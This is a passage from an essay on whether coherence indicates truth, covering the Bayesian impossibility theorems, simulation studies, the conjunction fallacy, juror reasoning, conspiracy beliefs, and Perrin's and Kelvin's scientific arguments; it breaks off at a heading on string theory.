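4. More coherent sets are more probable, other things being equal.

Bovens and Hartmann compare their impossibility result to the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of turning voters' rankings into a group ranking can meet a few modest conditions. They would give up the third assumption, that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. If one patient's symptoms all point to the same disease and another's rarely occur together, the first set of symptoms is clearly more coherent. But when some symptoms support each other and others conflict, there may be no answer to which set is more coherent. Bovens and Hartmann (2004), in *Coherence*, therefore construct a ranking that leaves some pairs of sets uncompared.

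We could also count S and T as equally coherent. Olsson pointed out that the proof doesn't rule this out if we require only that a higher coherence score mean a higher probability, and Meijs and Douven made the same suggestion. Either way, we can't use coherence to choose between S and T.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a measure could still be right most of the time. If we always chose S, we would gain 9 percentage points when x is 0.2 and lose less than a fifth of a point when x is 0.8. If two sets have only two claims each and start with the same probability of being wholly true, their ranking never reverses as x changes. The set with the smaller chance of having exactly one false claim is more probable at every x.

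Meijs and Douven give an example that is harder to dismiss as a tie. One set of claims is that this chair is brown, electrons are negatively charged and today is Thursday. The other is that this bird is black, is a crow and has a lifelong mate. Meijs and Douven choose probabilities that make the two sets equally likely to be entirely true initially. The claims in the first set are independent, while those in the second support one another and overlap more. The second set is surely more coherent, but for some values of x the first is more probable.

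This is possible because the comparison holds joint probability fixed. If two sets have the same joint probability but only one has claims that support one another, the product of that set's individual probabilities must be lower. The bird set has less probable claims that support one another, while the chair set reaches the same joint probability with more probable claims that don't.

### Two witnesses and a random guess

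Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proved a different theorem about a simpler case, in which two independent witnesses both say that John did it. Each witness has a chance r of being completely reliable, and otherwise guesses at random. If h is the probability that John is guilty before anyone speaks, the probability after both witnesses name him is

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

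With 100 suspects and a 20 percent chance that each witness is reliable, this probability is 87 percent, as it was for Lewis's witnesses. The next table also shows the result for smaller groups of equally likely suspects.

| Suspects | r = 20% | r = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.2% | 98.8% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 99.2% |
| 100 | 87.2% | 99.9% |

Adding suspects makes John less likely to be guilty before we hear the witnesses, but it also makes two guesses less likely to agree on him. When r is 20 percent, the first effect is stronger up to six suspects and the second is stronger after that. The probability is always lowest when h equals r/(1 + r), which is 1/6 if r is 20 percent and 4/9 if r is 80 percent.

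Now compare two suspects with six. The witnesses agree with each other in both cases, so a measure of coherence can distinguish the cases only by h. A measure that gives the higher score to six suspects, as Shogenji's ratio does, is wrong when r is 20 percent, and one that gives the higher score to two is wrong when r is 80 percent. Olsson proved that every measure that treats some pairs of agreeing witnesses as more coherent than others will fail like this for some value of r. Overlap avoids this failure because it gives all such pairs a score of 1, but for the same reason it cannot help us decide which pair to believe.

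Olsson concluded that coherence is logically impossible to define because nothing can meet all three demands that philosophers place on it. In his view, they want it to depend only on what the sources say, to give some indication of how probable those claims are, and never to mislead us in a fair comparison.

Meijs and Douven reply that we have no clear intuition about which of two perfectly agreeing pairs is more coherent, so it does no harm to score them equally. Olsson answers that witnesses in court often agree completely, and that we would like to know whether the probability of guilt is 56 percent or 87 percent. We can find out only by estimating how reliable the witnesses are and how many other suspects there could be. With those estimates, we can calculate the probability directly and no longer need a coherence score.

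### What should we hold equal?

Both theorems depend on which other factors we hold fixed. Bovens and Hartmann hold fixed the reliability of the sources and the starting probability that all the claims are true. Olsson holds only reliability fixed. He argues that the starting probability is too closely tied to coherence to count as a separate factor, since Shogenji's ratio depends on it.

Meijs and Douven think Olsson asks for too much separation. Even when the joint probability is fixed, Shogenji's ratio can still take any value from that probability upward. They suggest holding fixed the probability of each individual claim instead. That would rule out the comparison between the chair and the bird, because their individual claims aren't equally probable. They knew of no counterexample to the link between coherence and truth under this condition, but they had no proof that none exists.

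Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, did find conditions that guarantee the link for Shogenji's ratio. We hold three things fixed:

- the product of the probabilities of the individual claims, which Shogenji calls their total individual strength
- the reliability of the sources
- the probability of receiving the reports at all

The proof is short. By Bayes's theorem, and because the sources are independent, the probability that all the claims are true after the reports is

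P(all true) × P(report 1 | claim 1) × P(report 2 | claim 2) × … / P(reports)

Everything here is fixed except P(all true). P(all true) is also the numerator of Shogenji's ratio, and the denominator is fixed, so when the ratio rises, the probability after the reports must rise too.

Schupbach's reasoning is valid, but his conclusion comes almost entirely from his conditions. Holding the probability of the reports fixed amounts to fixing the denominator of Bovens and Hartmann's formula, which is where all the differences between S and T were. With that fixed, he shows only that a set that starts out more probable ends up more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that if we keep adding conditions of this kind, coherence will lead to truth by definition. In practice, we would almost never find two rival theories that matched in all three respects. Schupbach claims only that Bovens and Hartmann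 need to argue for their conditions, not that his own are correct.

Even under generous conditions, averaging measures can give a higher coherence score to a set of claims that is less likely to be true. Meijs and Douven compared two sets of three claims with the same total individual strength, leaving reports aside. The first set scored higher on five averaging measures, but the probability that all its claims were true was 0.04 percent, against 0.1 percent for the second. The first set got its high average from two claims that were almost always true together, although the third claim conflicted with both. Likewise, a theory with a tightly connected core can have a high average score even if another part makes the theory as a whole almost certainly false.

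Perhaps coherence shows that the sources are reliable, even if it doesn't show that everything they say is true. Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that Shogenji's ratio indicates reliability in some simple cases, but Schubert later proved in *Is coherence conducive to reliability?* (2012) that no measure of coherence does so in general.

Lydia McGrew made a more useful change in 2016. She asks how well a set of evidence supports a hypothesis, rather than how likely the reported claims are to be true together. John's gun, his bank deposit and his presence at the scene interest us because they bear on whether he committed the robbery. For McGrew, these facts are coherent for the hypothesis of his guilt if together they make it more probable and each contributes to the increase, so coherence in this sense always supports the hypothesis.

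That link also holds by definition, but detectives and scientists usually ask McGrew's question. This question also avoids the problem with Tweety, since we no longer have to combine claims until the whole story becomes improbable. The answer still depends on likelihood ratios and on whether the pieces of evidence are independent, and we can't determine it from how well the claims fit together.

Olsson doubts that Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence avoids the theorems, even though it does not use these measures. He argues that, in any framework, the content of a set of claims alone can never determine how likely they are to be true, because that also depends on their sources. Thagard himself had doubts about measuring the coherence of part of a system, because each claim's standing also depends on its rivals. In his 2000 book *Coherence in Thought and Action*, he questioned whether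 we can quantify the claim that Darwin's theory is more coherent than creationism.

### Is coherence right on average?

Coherence could be a useful test of truth even if it sometimes fails. Staffan Angere used computer simulations to find out how often greater coherence goes with a greater probability of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, higher coherence usually came with higher probability for almost all the well-known measures of coherence, though some measures did better than others. This is compatible with the impossibility theorems, since one counterexample for each measure is enough to prove them.

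Whereas Angere's simulations concern probability, Hartmann and Trpin tested whether coherence can pick out sets of claims that are true. Their main measure was new and combines the two ideas in the party example. It divides the overlap of the claims by the overlap they would have if they were independent, so a score above 1 means that they overlap more than expected by chance. The reports from the first party score about 0.93 and those from the second about 4.25, which is the result Hartmann and Trpin wanted. Unlike the averaging measures, this one is also quick to calculate for large sets.

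Each run of the simulation went roughly as follows:

1. The computer created between 5 and 100 possible worlds and gave each a random probability.
2. It made up between two and seven claims by choosing at random the worlds in which each claim was true.
3. It made up one piece of evidence for each claim in the same way, and kept only cases in which every piece of evidence made its claim more probable.
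4. It picked one world as the actual one, from among the worlds in which all the evidence was true.
5. It calculated how coherent the claims were and checked whether all of them were true in the actual world.

Hartmann and Trpin repeated this many times, holding the starting probability that all the claims were true at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. They then scored each measure by how well it separated the wholly true sets from the others. The score is the chance that the measure gives a randomly chosen true set a higher number than a randomly chosen set containing a falsehood. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect measure would score 1.

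Hartmann and Trpin tested the new measure, the original overlap measure and two versions that average over parts of the set. All four did better than guessing, with average scores across all set sizes and starting probabilities ranging from about 0.56 to 0.72. The new measure had the best average, and one of the averaging measures did about as well. The differences were clear only for the larger sets, and were not statistically significant for sets of two, three or four claims. They did not test Shogenji's ratio.

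These scores are useful but modest. At 0.7, the measure would rank the wrong set higher in three comparisons out of ten. Hartmann and Trpin give an example of three claims that together score 1.66 on the new measure, well above 1, although one of the claims is false in the actual world.

They conclude that coherence is "likely to be our best available guide to truth" when we lack more direct evidence. But they compared measures of coherence only with one another, not with other guides such as a theory's record of predictions. Meijs and Douven had earlier suggested that we can't settle by proof whether the things people judge coherent tend to be true, because that is a question about the world. A simulation with random claims can't settle it either.

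The result also depends on the third and fourth steps, which guarantee that every claim has its own true supporting evidence. Hartmann and Trpin included these steps because fairy tales are coherent too. In their example, the true evidence that Mary lives on a farm makes it more probable that she has a little lamb, even if she has none. This guarantee is a strong version of what weak foundationalists require, since it rules out mistaken observations and forged documents. The computer also chose its claims at random, which a theory's author does not do, so a false theory can get a high score much more easily than a false set could in the simulation.

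## How can a coherent theory be false?

In Hartmann and Trpin's simulations, every claim had a true piece of evidence behind it, but claims can be coherent without any such evidence. The motives, alibis and train times in a good detective novel fit together better than the evidence in most real cases, even though the story is invented. According to the isolation objection, if coherence is only a relation among claims, a system of claims can be highly coherent without any connection to the world.

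The alternative systems objection is that any coherent system could have rivals that are just as coherent but incompatible with it. A mystery novelist could rewrite the last chapter to make the butler the culprit instead of the nephew, adjust two alibis, and have a second book as coherent as the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, coherence alone would then justify whichever system a person happened to believe.

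### Observation and crosswords

BonJour's answer in 1985 relied on what he called cognitively spontaneous beliefs, which occur to us without our choosing or inferring them. For example, someone looks up and finds herself believing that there is a red book on the desk. BonJour required a system to count many such beliefs as reliable, so that it has to keep absorbing new ones, including ones that don't fit. A made-up system would soon become incoherent. If a system stays coherent for a long time while absorbing these beliefs, he argued, the best explanation is that it roughly matches the world.

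This describes well how observation constrains a theory, but it may not be coherentism. A novel's narrator can make observations on every page and consider them reliable. To exclude the novel, we have to require that the observations really come from the world, and then coherence is no longer the only test. Susan Haack made this criticism in her 1993 book *Evidence and Inquiry*. The proof about worthless witnesses raises another problem, because agreement among independent spontaneous beliefs is evidence only if each belief has some credibility to begin with.

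Haack compared justified belief to a crossword. The clues stand for experience, and the entries already filled in stand for a person's other beliefs. How confident we should be of an entry depends on how well it fits its clue and the crossing entries, how secure those entries are without it, and how much of the puzzle we have finished. The second condition keeps the mutual support from being circular, because a crossing entry adds no confidence if it has no other support. Haack called her view "foundherentism" and regarded it as an alternative to both foundationalism and coherentism. She was right not to call it coherentism, because words that fit each other but not the clues don't solve the puzzle.

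A crossword can sometimes have more than one solution that fits every clue. On election day in 1996, the *New York Times* printed a crossword by Jeremiah Farrell with a clue about the lead story in the next day's paper. Solvers could write either CLINTON ELECTED or BOB DOLE ELECTED, because all seven crossing clues worked both ways. The "black Halloween animal", for example, could be a cat or a bat. Only the vote could show which solution was right.

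The best reply to the alternative systems objection is that crosswords with two solutions are very rare. Most have only one because nearly every letter has to satisfy two clues, and a theory that has to fit many independent observations will similarly have few serious rivals. But Farrell could make a crossword with a second solution because he wrote the clues himself.

### Choosing the facts

A theorist can often choose which facts to explain. Suppose a detective checks 20 facts about a suspect. Each has an 80 percent chance of fitting her case if he is guilty and a 40 percent chance if he is innocent, and the facts are conditionally independent. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4, or 2, for a fact that fits and 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, for one that doesn't.

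Suppose an investigator checks 20 facts against her theory that a suspect is guilty. Even if he is innocent, about 8 of them will fit. If she reports only those 8, each of which doubles the odds of his guilt, they seem to make the odds 256 times higher. But the other 12 each cut the odds to a third, so all 20 together make them about 2,000 times lower. Her theory can therefore be false even though everything she reported is true and fits together. We can guard against this by asking how she chose the facts, or by having someone else make the list.

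### Adjusting the theory

A theorist can make a false theory fit the facts by adjusting it. Suppose a theory has ten yes-or-no settings and must explain ten yes-or-no facts. It has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions, one for every possible pattern of facts, so one version was bound to fit even if the theory is false. We can therefore use the fit to choose a version, but it isn't evidence for the underlying theory.

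Now suppose we fix the settings and use the theory to predict ten new facts. If the theory is true, it will get all ten right, but if it is false and does no better than guessing, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. Ten successful predictions multiply the odds in its favor by 1,024, while the ten facts we used to choose the settings left the odds unchanged. Most measures of how much a theory explains would count both sets of facts equally.

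Adjustment can also make a theory worse. Measurements contain errors, and a curve flexible enough to pass through every point will follow the errors too, so it will often predict the next point badly, a problem statisticians call overfitting. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that overfitting is a good reason to trust successful predictions more than fits to existing data, since someone who doesn't yet have the data can't overfit them.

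### Does it matter when the evidence came?

None of this shows that timing matters in itself. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary", because the relation between a hypothesis and the evidence is the same whichever came first. Mercury's orbit supports this view. Astronomers had known about its unexplained motion for more than fifty years before Einstein's theory, but he couldn't have adjusted the theory to fit it, so the motion was still strong evidence for the theory.

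Patrick Maher gave an example in 1988 that makes timing seem important. In a version with smaller numbers, Anna writes down the results of 20 coin tosses in advance and gets them all right. Ben watches the same 20 tosses and then writes down the results. Both then predict that the next toss will be heads. Most of us would trust Anna much more, although their lists are identical.

Suppose that one person in 10,000 has a method for foreseeing coin tosses. Anyone else would get 20 right about once in a million tries, so Anna's success raises the probability that she has such a method from 0.01 percent to about 99 percent. Ben's list would have been correct whether or not he had such a method. The timing matters here because it is evidence of how each of them made the list. If we already knew that Anna had been guessing, her success would give us no reason to trust her about the next toss.

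Predicting in advance doesn't always prevent selection. If a million people guess 20 coin tosses, about one will get every toss right, and we may hear only from that one. So Keynes seems to be right that, in principle, what matters is whether the theory would have fit the evidence even if it were false. But we rarely see a theorist's discarded drafts, so a public prediction is often the best sign we have that nobody adjusted the theory to fit.

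### Linda the bank teller

People can mistake a good fit for a high probability, even when nobody has rigged the evidence. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

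Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so choosing the second claim is an example of the conjunction fallacy. The table also includes two tests on other subjects, one of them about Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title.

| Test | Participants | Favored the more detailed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: choose the more probable claim | 142 students | 85% |
| Linda: rate each claim from 1 to 9 | 119 students | 82% |
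| Linda: same, but "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 students | 57% |
| Linda: choose which claim to bet on for $10 | 60 students | 56% |
| Linda: rate each claim, after several statistics courses | 64 graduate students | 36% |
| Borg will lose the first set, or lose it but win the match | 93 adults | 72% |
| A patient will have a rare symptom, or that symptom and a common one | 103 physicians | 91% on average |

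Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance. When participants ranked a longer list of claims about Linda, the average rankings by probability and by how well she matched each type had a correlation of 0.98. Adding that the bank teller is a feminist makes the claim fit Linda's description, much as adding that Tweety is a penguin made that story coherent.

The mistake makes some sense. Suppose that 10 of 100 female bank tellers are active feminists, and that Linda's description fits 5 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. The description then fits 50 percent of the feminist bank tellers but only 14 percent of all the bank tellers, so in one sense the longer claim explains it better. But only 5 of the 14 bank tellers who fit the description are feminists. Tversky and Kahneman considered whether people were judging how likely the description was given each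 claim, instead of how likely each claim was given the description. They replied that this can't account for the Borg result, because it makes no sense to ask how likely Borg is to reach the final given what happens in it.

Critics have suggested that people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", or misunderstand the word "and". Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested the second idea on 1,032 people. Each person was given one description and estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fit it. The average estimate was about 10 for "bank tellers" and 19 for "bank tellers and feminists". It was 20 for "bank tellers and are feminists", so misunderstanding "and" doesn't seem to explain the higher estimates.

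But the effect disappeared in the other case, a rebellious man named James from a family of artists. People estimated that 18 of 100 men like him were Republicans and 15 were both Republicans and artists, so a detail that fits does not always make a claim seem more probable.

The fallacy also affects forecasts. *Conjunction Fallacy* discusses an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the chance of the same break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave higher probabilities. The invasion supplied a reason for the break. Since each group saw only one statement, the first group had no reason to read its statement as excluding an invasion.

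### When the verdict changes the evidence

*Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* (Schubert and Olsson, 2013) summarizes research by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who found that jurors build stories from the evidence and choose the one that covers the most evidence and is most coherent. In a 1988 experiment, Pennington and Hastie changed only the order of the evidence in a murder trial. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defense's was arranged by witness, 78 percent of participants voted to convict. When they swapped the two arrangements, 31 percent did.

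Worse, people may change their view of the evidence to suit the story. In 1999 Keith Holyoak and the legal scholar Dan Simon asked students to judge several arguments in separate short passages. One was about whether an internet message board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. The students then decided a libel case that depended on the same arguments, in which a company had sued an investor for posting a damaging message about it.

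At first, a student's opinions on the different arguments were largely unrelated. After the verdict, students tended to think that most of the arguments favored the side they had chosen, whether that was the investor or the company. Their opinions had begun to line up before they reached a final decision. Learning something good or bad about the investor's character also changed their views on unrelated points, such as the message board. In 2004 Simon, Chadwick Snow and Stephen Read reported similar shifts in how people judged the evidence against a man accused of theft.

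ECHO does the same thing, because activation flows both ways along its links. In the robbery network with the stronger negative link, all four observations start equal, and without any hypotheses each would settle at an activation of 0.44. Once the hypothesis that John did it wins, the observation that he deposited a large sum settles at 0.58, while the observation that Bill left town falls to 0.27, even though there is no new evidence about whether Bill left.

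If other evidence shows that John is guilty, we should put more trust in a guard who said he saw him. But it is a mistake to treat that extra trust as further evidence against John, because it came from the case against him. A juror who does this will be more certain than the evidence allows, and will see little evidence on the other side.

It can also be sensible to distrust evidence that doesn't fit. Trpin and Justin simulated agents who took a drop in coherence as a sign that their evidence was faulty. This made the agents' beliefs more accurate when the errors were random. It tended to mislead them when the evidence was biased in one direction, because the false reports then agreed with one another and made a true report look mistaken.

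### Judging witnesses who agree

People do better in some tests with several witnesses. Harris and Hahn (2009), in *Bayesian rationality in evaluating multiple testimonies*, compared people's judgments with a version of Bayes's theorem that separates the effects of prior belief, the witnesses' reliability and the coherence of their reports. They found that people took account of all three.

However, people can be sensitive to the right things and still combine them incorrectly. In 2025, Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch gave 60 people a problem about whether someone had stolen a company's petty cash (*Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*). If there was a theft, one employee, Chris, had a 95 percent chance of reporting it, and the others each had a 15 percent chance. All of them had a 10 percent chance of reporting a theft that hadn't happened. Chris's report therefore has a likelihood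 ratio of 9.5, and each of the others' reports has a ratio of 1.5. If the probability of theft starts at 50 percent, Chris's report raises it to 90.5 percent, and reports from two of the others raise it to 93.4 and then 95.5 percent.

After each new report, participants said whether theft had become more likely, less likely or stayed just as likely. Only about half gave the right answer at each stage, and 19 of the 60 were right every time. Most of the rest thought the extra report made no difference. In an earlier study by the same researchers, only 8 people realized that Chris and a weaker witness together are more convincing than Chris alone. Perhaps people average the witnesses' reliability when they should be adding up the evidence.

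Here people gave too little credit to a second source that was real evidence. They made the opposite error about Linda, when they gave too much credit to a detail that fit but came with no evidence of its own. People may therefore be too easily persuaded by a single author's detailed story and not persuaded enough by a few dull reports that agree.

### Dead and alive

A well-known 2012 paper, *Dead and Alive*, seems to show people ignoring coherence altogether. Wood, Douglas and Sutton asked 137 British students how far they agreed with conspiracy theories about Princess Diana. Students who believed more strongly that she faked her own death also tended to believe more strongly that business enemies of the Al-Fayed family killed her (a correlation of 0.25). In a second study, of 102 students, those who believed more strongly that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided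 his compound also tended to believe more strongly that he was still alive (0.21).

Wood and colleagues explained this with Thagard's theory. Both stories about bin Laden fit the idea that the authorities are hiding something, and that shared fit could outweigh the conflict between them. When they took belief in a cover-up into account, the link between believing one story and believing the other disappeared.

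But a positive correlation doesn't mean anyone believes both theories. Suppose 100 people rate two contradictory theories from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eighty give both a 1, ten give the first a 5 and the second a 2, and ten do the reverse. Nobody agrees with both, yet the correlation is 0.38, because the eighty skeptics give both theories low ratings. In the Diana study, the average rating for the theory that Diana faked her death was only 1.52 out of 7.

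Hagen (2018) criticized the study in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*. *Just Dead, Not Alive* (van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues, 2023) later tested the alternative explanation in four studies with 7,641 participants, who were also asked whether they accepted the official account of each event. The overall correlation between belief in one theory and belief in a contradictory one was 0.40, much as before. Among people who rejected the official account, it was −0.13, and −0.25 when one theory said that a person was dead and the other implied that he or she was alive. In the first study, people who didn't believe Diana's death was an accident gave an average rating of 3.68 out of 5 to the theory that the government killed her, and 1.31 to the theory that she faked her death.

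There were exceptions. In the Dutch study, people who rejected the official account of climate change were more likely to believe that it isn't happening if they also believed that it is happening but humans aren't causing it (0.33). Even this could reflect uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Diana died in an accident, an 8 percent chance that she was murdered and a 2 percent chance that she faked her death. If he lowers the first figure to 10 percent and keeps the other two in proportion, they rise to 72 and 18 percent. He now finds both theories nine times as likely, without contradicting himself.

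Most people who believe a conspiracy theory probably don't also believe its opposite, so checking their beliefs for contradictions won't reveal much. The theory that the government killed Princess Diana is consistent, and a cover-up explains why nobody has found proof. But we would also expect no proof if there had been no murder, so the lack of proof is not evidence for the theory, even though the theory explains it.

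## How has the test fared in science?

Scientists have sometimes had to judge a theory by its coherence for decades before anyone could check it, so we can compare their judgments with later evidence. Coherence led physicists to the right answer about atoms but misled Lord Kelvin about the age of the Earth. Nobody knows yet whether it has led string theorists to the right answer.

### Counting molecules

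In 1808 the English chemist John Dalton proposed that every element consists of atoms of its own kind. Three years later Amedeo Avogadro added that equal volumes of any two gases, at the same temperature and pressure, contain the same number of molecules. Chemists could then work out that a water molecule weighs nine times as much as a hydrogen molecule, but not how much either weighs. They needed Avogadro's number, N, to calculate those weights. N is the number of molecules in 2 grams of hydrogen or 32 grams of oxygen.

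The theory also conflicted seriously with measurements. Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulfur vapor and couldn't reconcile them with Avogadro's rule. In 1836 he said that if he had his way, he would erase the word "atom" from science. Later physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules. If molecules are smooth, hard balls, this explanation implied a ratio of 1.67 between two measures of a gas's capacity for heat, but experiments gave 1.4. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell wrote that this discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis". *Scientific Realism and Classical Physics* (2008) names three prominent doubters: Wilhelm Ostwald and Georg Helm, who regarded atoms as mathematical constructs, and Ernst Mach, who doubted that they exist.

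In 1908 the French physicist Jean Perrin found a way to weigh a molecule with a microscope. He suspended tiny grains of resin in water, where they jitter constantly. According to the atomic theory, this jittering, called Brownian motion, happens because water molecules keep hitting the grains. Perrin assumed that a grain behaves like a very large molecule, so that the grains should thin out with height as the air does. With rounded figures, the calculation goes like this:

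1. Oxygen in the air becomes half as dense about every 5.4 kilometers.
2. In one of Perrin's preparations, the number of grains halved about every 0.03 millimeters.
3. In the water, each grain therefore weighed about 180 million times as much as an oxygen molecule.
4. From its size and density, a grain weighed about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams after allowing for the water's buoyancy, so an oxygen molecule weighs about 4.6 × 10⁻²³ grams.
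5. Thirty-two grams of oxygen therefore contain about 6.9 × 10²³ molecules.

Other methods did not use grains in water. For example, releasing 1 gram of hydrogen from a solution takes about 96,500 coulombs of electric charge. If that gram contains N atoms, and each carries the same small charge e, then N × e = 96,500. N can therefore be calculated by measuring e, for instance on electrified droplets.

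Perrin compared thirteen determinations of Avogadro's number in his 1913 book *Atoms*. *Viscosity from Newton to Modern Non-equilibrium Statistical Mechanics* reports that they ranged from 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³. The table shows seven of them.

| What Perrin used | N (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| How grains thin out with height | 6.8 |
| How far grains wander in a given time | 6.9 |
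| Scattering of sunlight by the air, which makes the sky blue | 6.0 |
| Charge on droplets | 6.8 |
| Heat radiation | 6.4 |
| Helium given off by radium | 6.4 |

The modern value of Avogadro's number is 6.02 × 10²³. *Cosmology and Convention* (2017) quotes Perrin: "Our wonder is aroused at the very remarkable agreement".

If there were no atoms, Avogadro's number would be meaningless, and nothing would make the results agree. Some of the thirteen methods overlap, so we count only six kinds of phenomenon: viscosity, Brownian motion, scattered light, heat radiation, charged droplets and radioactivity. Suppose that, without atoms, each kind would give a figure between 10²³ and 10²⁴, distributed evenly on a logarithmic scale. The chance that all six would fall within a range as narrow as 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³ is about 1 in 21,000. This estimate favors the doubters, because without atoms the figures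 could differ by much more than a factor of ten.

### What did the agreement show?

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that the agreement has a common cause. He reasoned that the experiments had almost nothing in common except that each involved molecules, so molecules must explain why they gave the same number. This is Lewis's argument about independent witnesses, applied to instruments instead of people.

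Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, disputes this reading. He points out that none of these experiments measures N unless we already assume the atomic theory. Counting grains at different heights is a way of weighing molecules only if there are molecules. In his view, physicists expect to be able to determine every important quantity in a theory by measurement, and they expect different ways of doing so to give the same value. The atomic theory had failed to meet these demands for a century, and Perrin's achievement was to meet them. That showed that the theory was a good basis for more physics, but not that atoms exist. Van Fraassen adds that Perrin took atoms for granted from the start and pictured molecules as balls that were both perfectly hard and perfectly elastic, which is a contradiction.

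He is right that Perrin's picture of molecules was wrong. But assuming a theory doesn't guarantee that its measurements will agree. Dumas assumed the atomic theory too, and his results conflicted. Van Fraassen accepts that Perrin's results could also have disagreed. If they very probably would have disagreed in a world without atoms, their agreement is evidence for atoms. Their agreement can't rule out a world without atoms in which everything we observe is as if there were atoms, but we have no reason to consider such a world likely to begin with. So Perrin had strong evidence that matter comes in countable pieces, though not that the pieces are little balls.

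Perrin noted that we can set two formulas for N equal and remove any reference to molecules, leaving a connection between two observable phenomena, such as Brownian motion and the decay of radium. These had seemed unrelated, so this is also a good example of unification in Myrvold's sense.

The conflict over heat capacity was still unresolved when physicists discussed it in 1911 at the first Solvay Conference, where Perrin presented his results. Quantum theory later explained it, largely by showing that at ordinary temperatures most collisions are too weak to make simple gas molecules vibrate. Ostwald had accepted atoms by 1909 without waiting for this explanation, and microscope images of single atoms have since confirmed that he was right.

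### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, imagined that the Earth began as a hot ball and has been cooling from the surface inward ever since. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) compares this to putting a roast turkey in a freezer. At first only a thin outer layer is cold, so the temperature rises steeply just under the skin. As the cold layer thickens, the rise becomes more gradual. By measuring how steep it is, we can tell how long the turkey has been there. For the Earth, the formula is

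age = T² / (π × κ × G²)

T is the starting temperature, which Kelvin estimated at 3,900 °C from experiments on melting rocks. G is the rise in temperature with depth, about 36 °C per kilometer in mines and boreholes. κ (kappa) measures how readily heat spreads through rock and is about 37 square meters per year. T divided by G is about 108,000 meters, so the formula gives an age of about 100 million years. Allowing for uncertainty in the measurements, Kelvin put the age between 24 million and 400 million years.

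He also calculated how long the Sun could have been shining. The only adequate source of energy anyone knew of was gravity, which heats matter as it falls together. Gravity could have kept the Sun shining for 100 million years at most, which fit his result for the Earth.

Many geologists thought the Earth was far older than Kelvin did. Andrew Ramsay told him in 1867 that he could suggest no limit to geological time, and agreed that it might have lasted ten billion years. Charles Darwin also wanted more time for natural selection than Kelvin allowed. But the geologists had no way to calculate an age, and Kelvin had a good argument that the Earth couldn't have gone on forever without running out of energy. By the end of the century they had accepted that the Earth's age was finite and were trying to estimate it themselves. In 1899 John Joly calculated from the salt in the oceans that they were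 80 to 90 million years old.

The Earth's heat, the Sun's energy and the sea's salt now all seemed to point to an age of no more than about 100 million years. The true figure is about 4.5 billion. The agreement was also much looser than Perrin's. Kelvin's highest figure for the Earth was about seventeen times his lowest, and the Sun gave only an upper limit, so the two calculations were almost certain to overlap. Geologists who made estimates after Kelvin knew what answer physics allowed, so their estimates may not have been independent.

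Kelvin's measurements were good. American Scientist reports that with today's best values his method still gives 24 to 96 million years. His mistakes were in what he assumed:

- No unknown source of energy exists. This was the error about the Sun, which gets its energy by fusing hydrogen into helium.
- The Earth is rigid, so heat can't travel through it in moving rock. This was the main error about the Earth.
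- The Earth has the same physical properties throughout. This also turned out to be false.

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the main error in 1894. He wrote to Kelvin privately, failed to persuade him and published his criticism in *Nature* the following year. Perry questioned Kelvin's assumptions rather than his arithmetic, asking what would happen if heat moved more easily deep in the Earth than near the surface. If the interior flows, even very slowly, it keeps bringing heat up from below, and the temperature under the surface can keep increasing steeply with depth for much longer. Perry calculated that with 50 kilometers of solid rock on top of a well-stirred fluid, the measurements would fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

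Kelvin thought he could rule this out because the tides showed that the outer part of the Earth was as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock might be rigid for a day but flow over a billion years. Kelvin should have found this easy to imagine, because one of his favorite demonstrations used a layer of shoemaker's wax, which seems solid but lets bullets sink through it within a year.

Adding the heat from radioactivity inside the Earth to Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age would have left it almost as wrong, although many people think radioactivity was what he had missed. In 100 million years, a rigid Earth would lose heat only from its outermost 100 kilometers, and the radioactive heat produced there is too small to change the answer much.

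Kelvin's range of 24 to 400 million years for the Earth's age allowed for errors in his measurements, but every figure in it assumed a rigid Earth. If there was a 20 percent chance that the Earth's interior could flow, measuring the temperature in more mines could not have made his method more than 80 percent likely to be sound. Thagard's test of ECHO had the same limitation, because he varied the weights but not the links.

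### String theory

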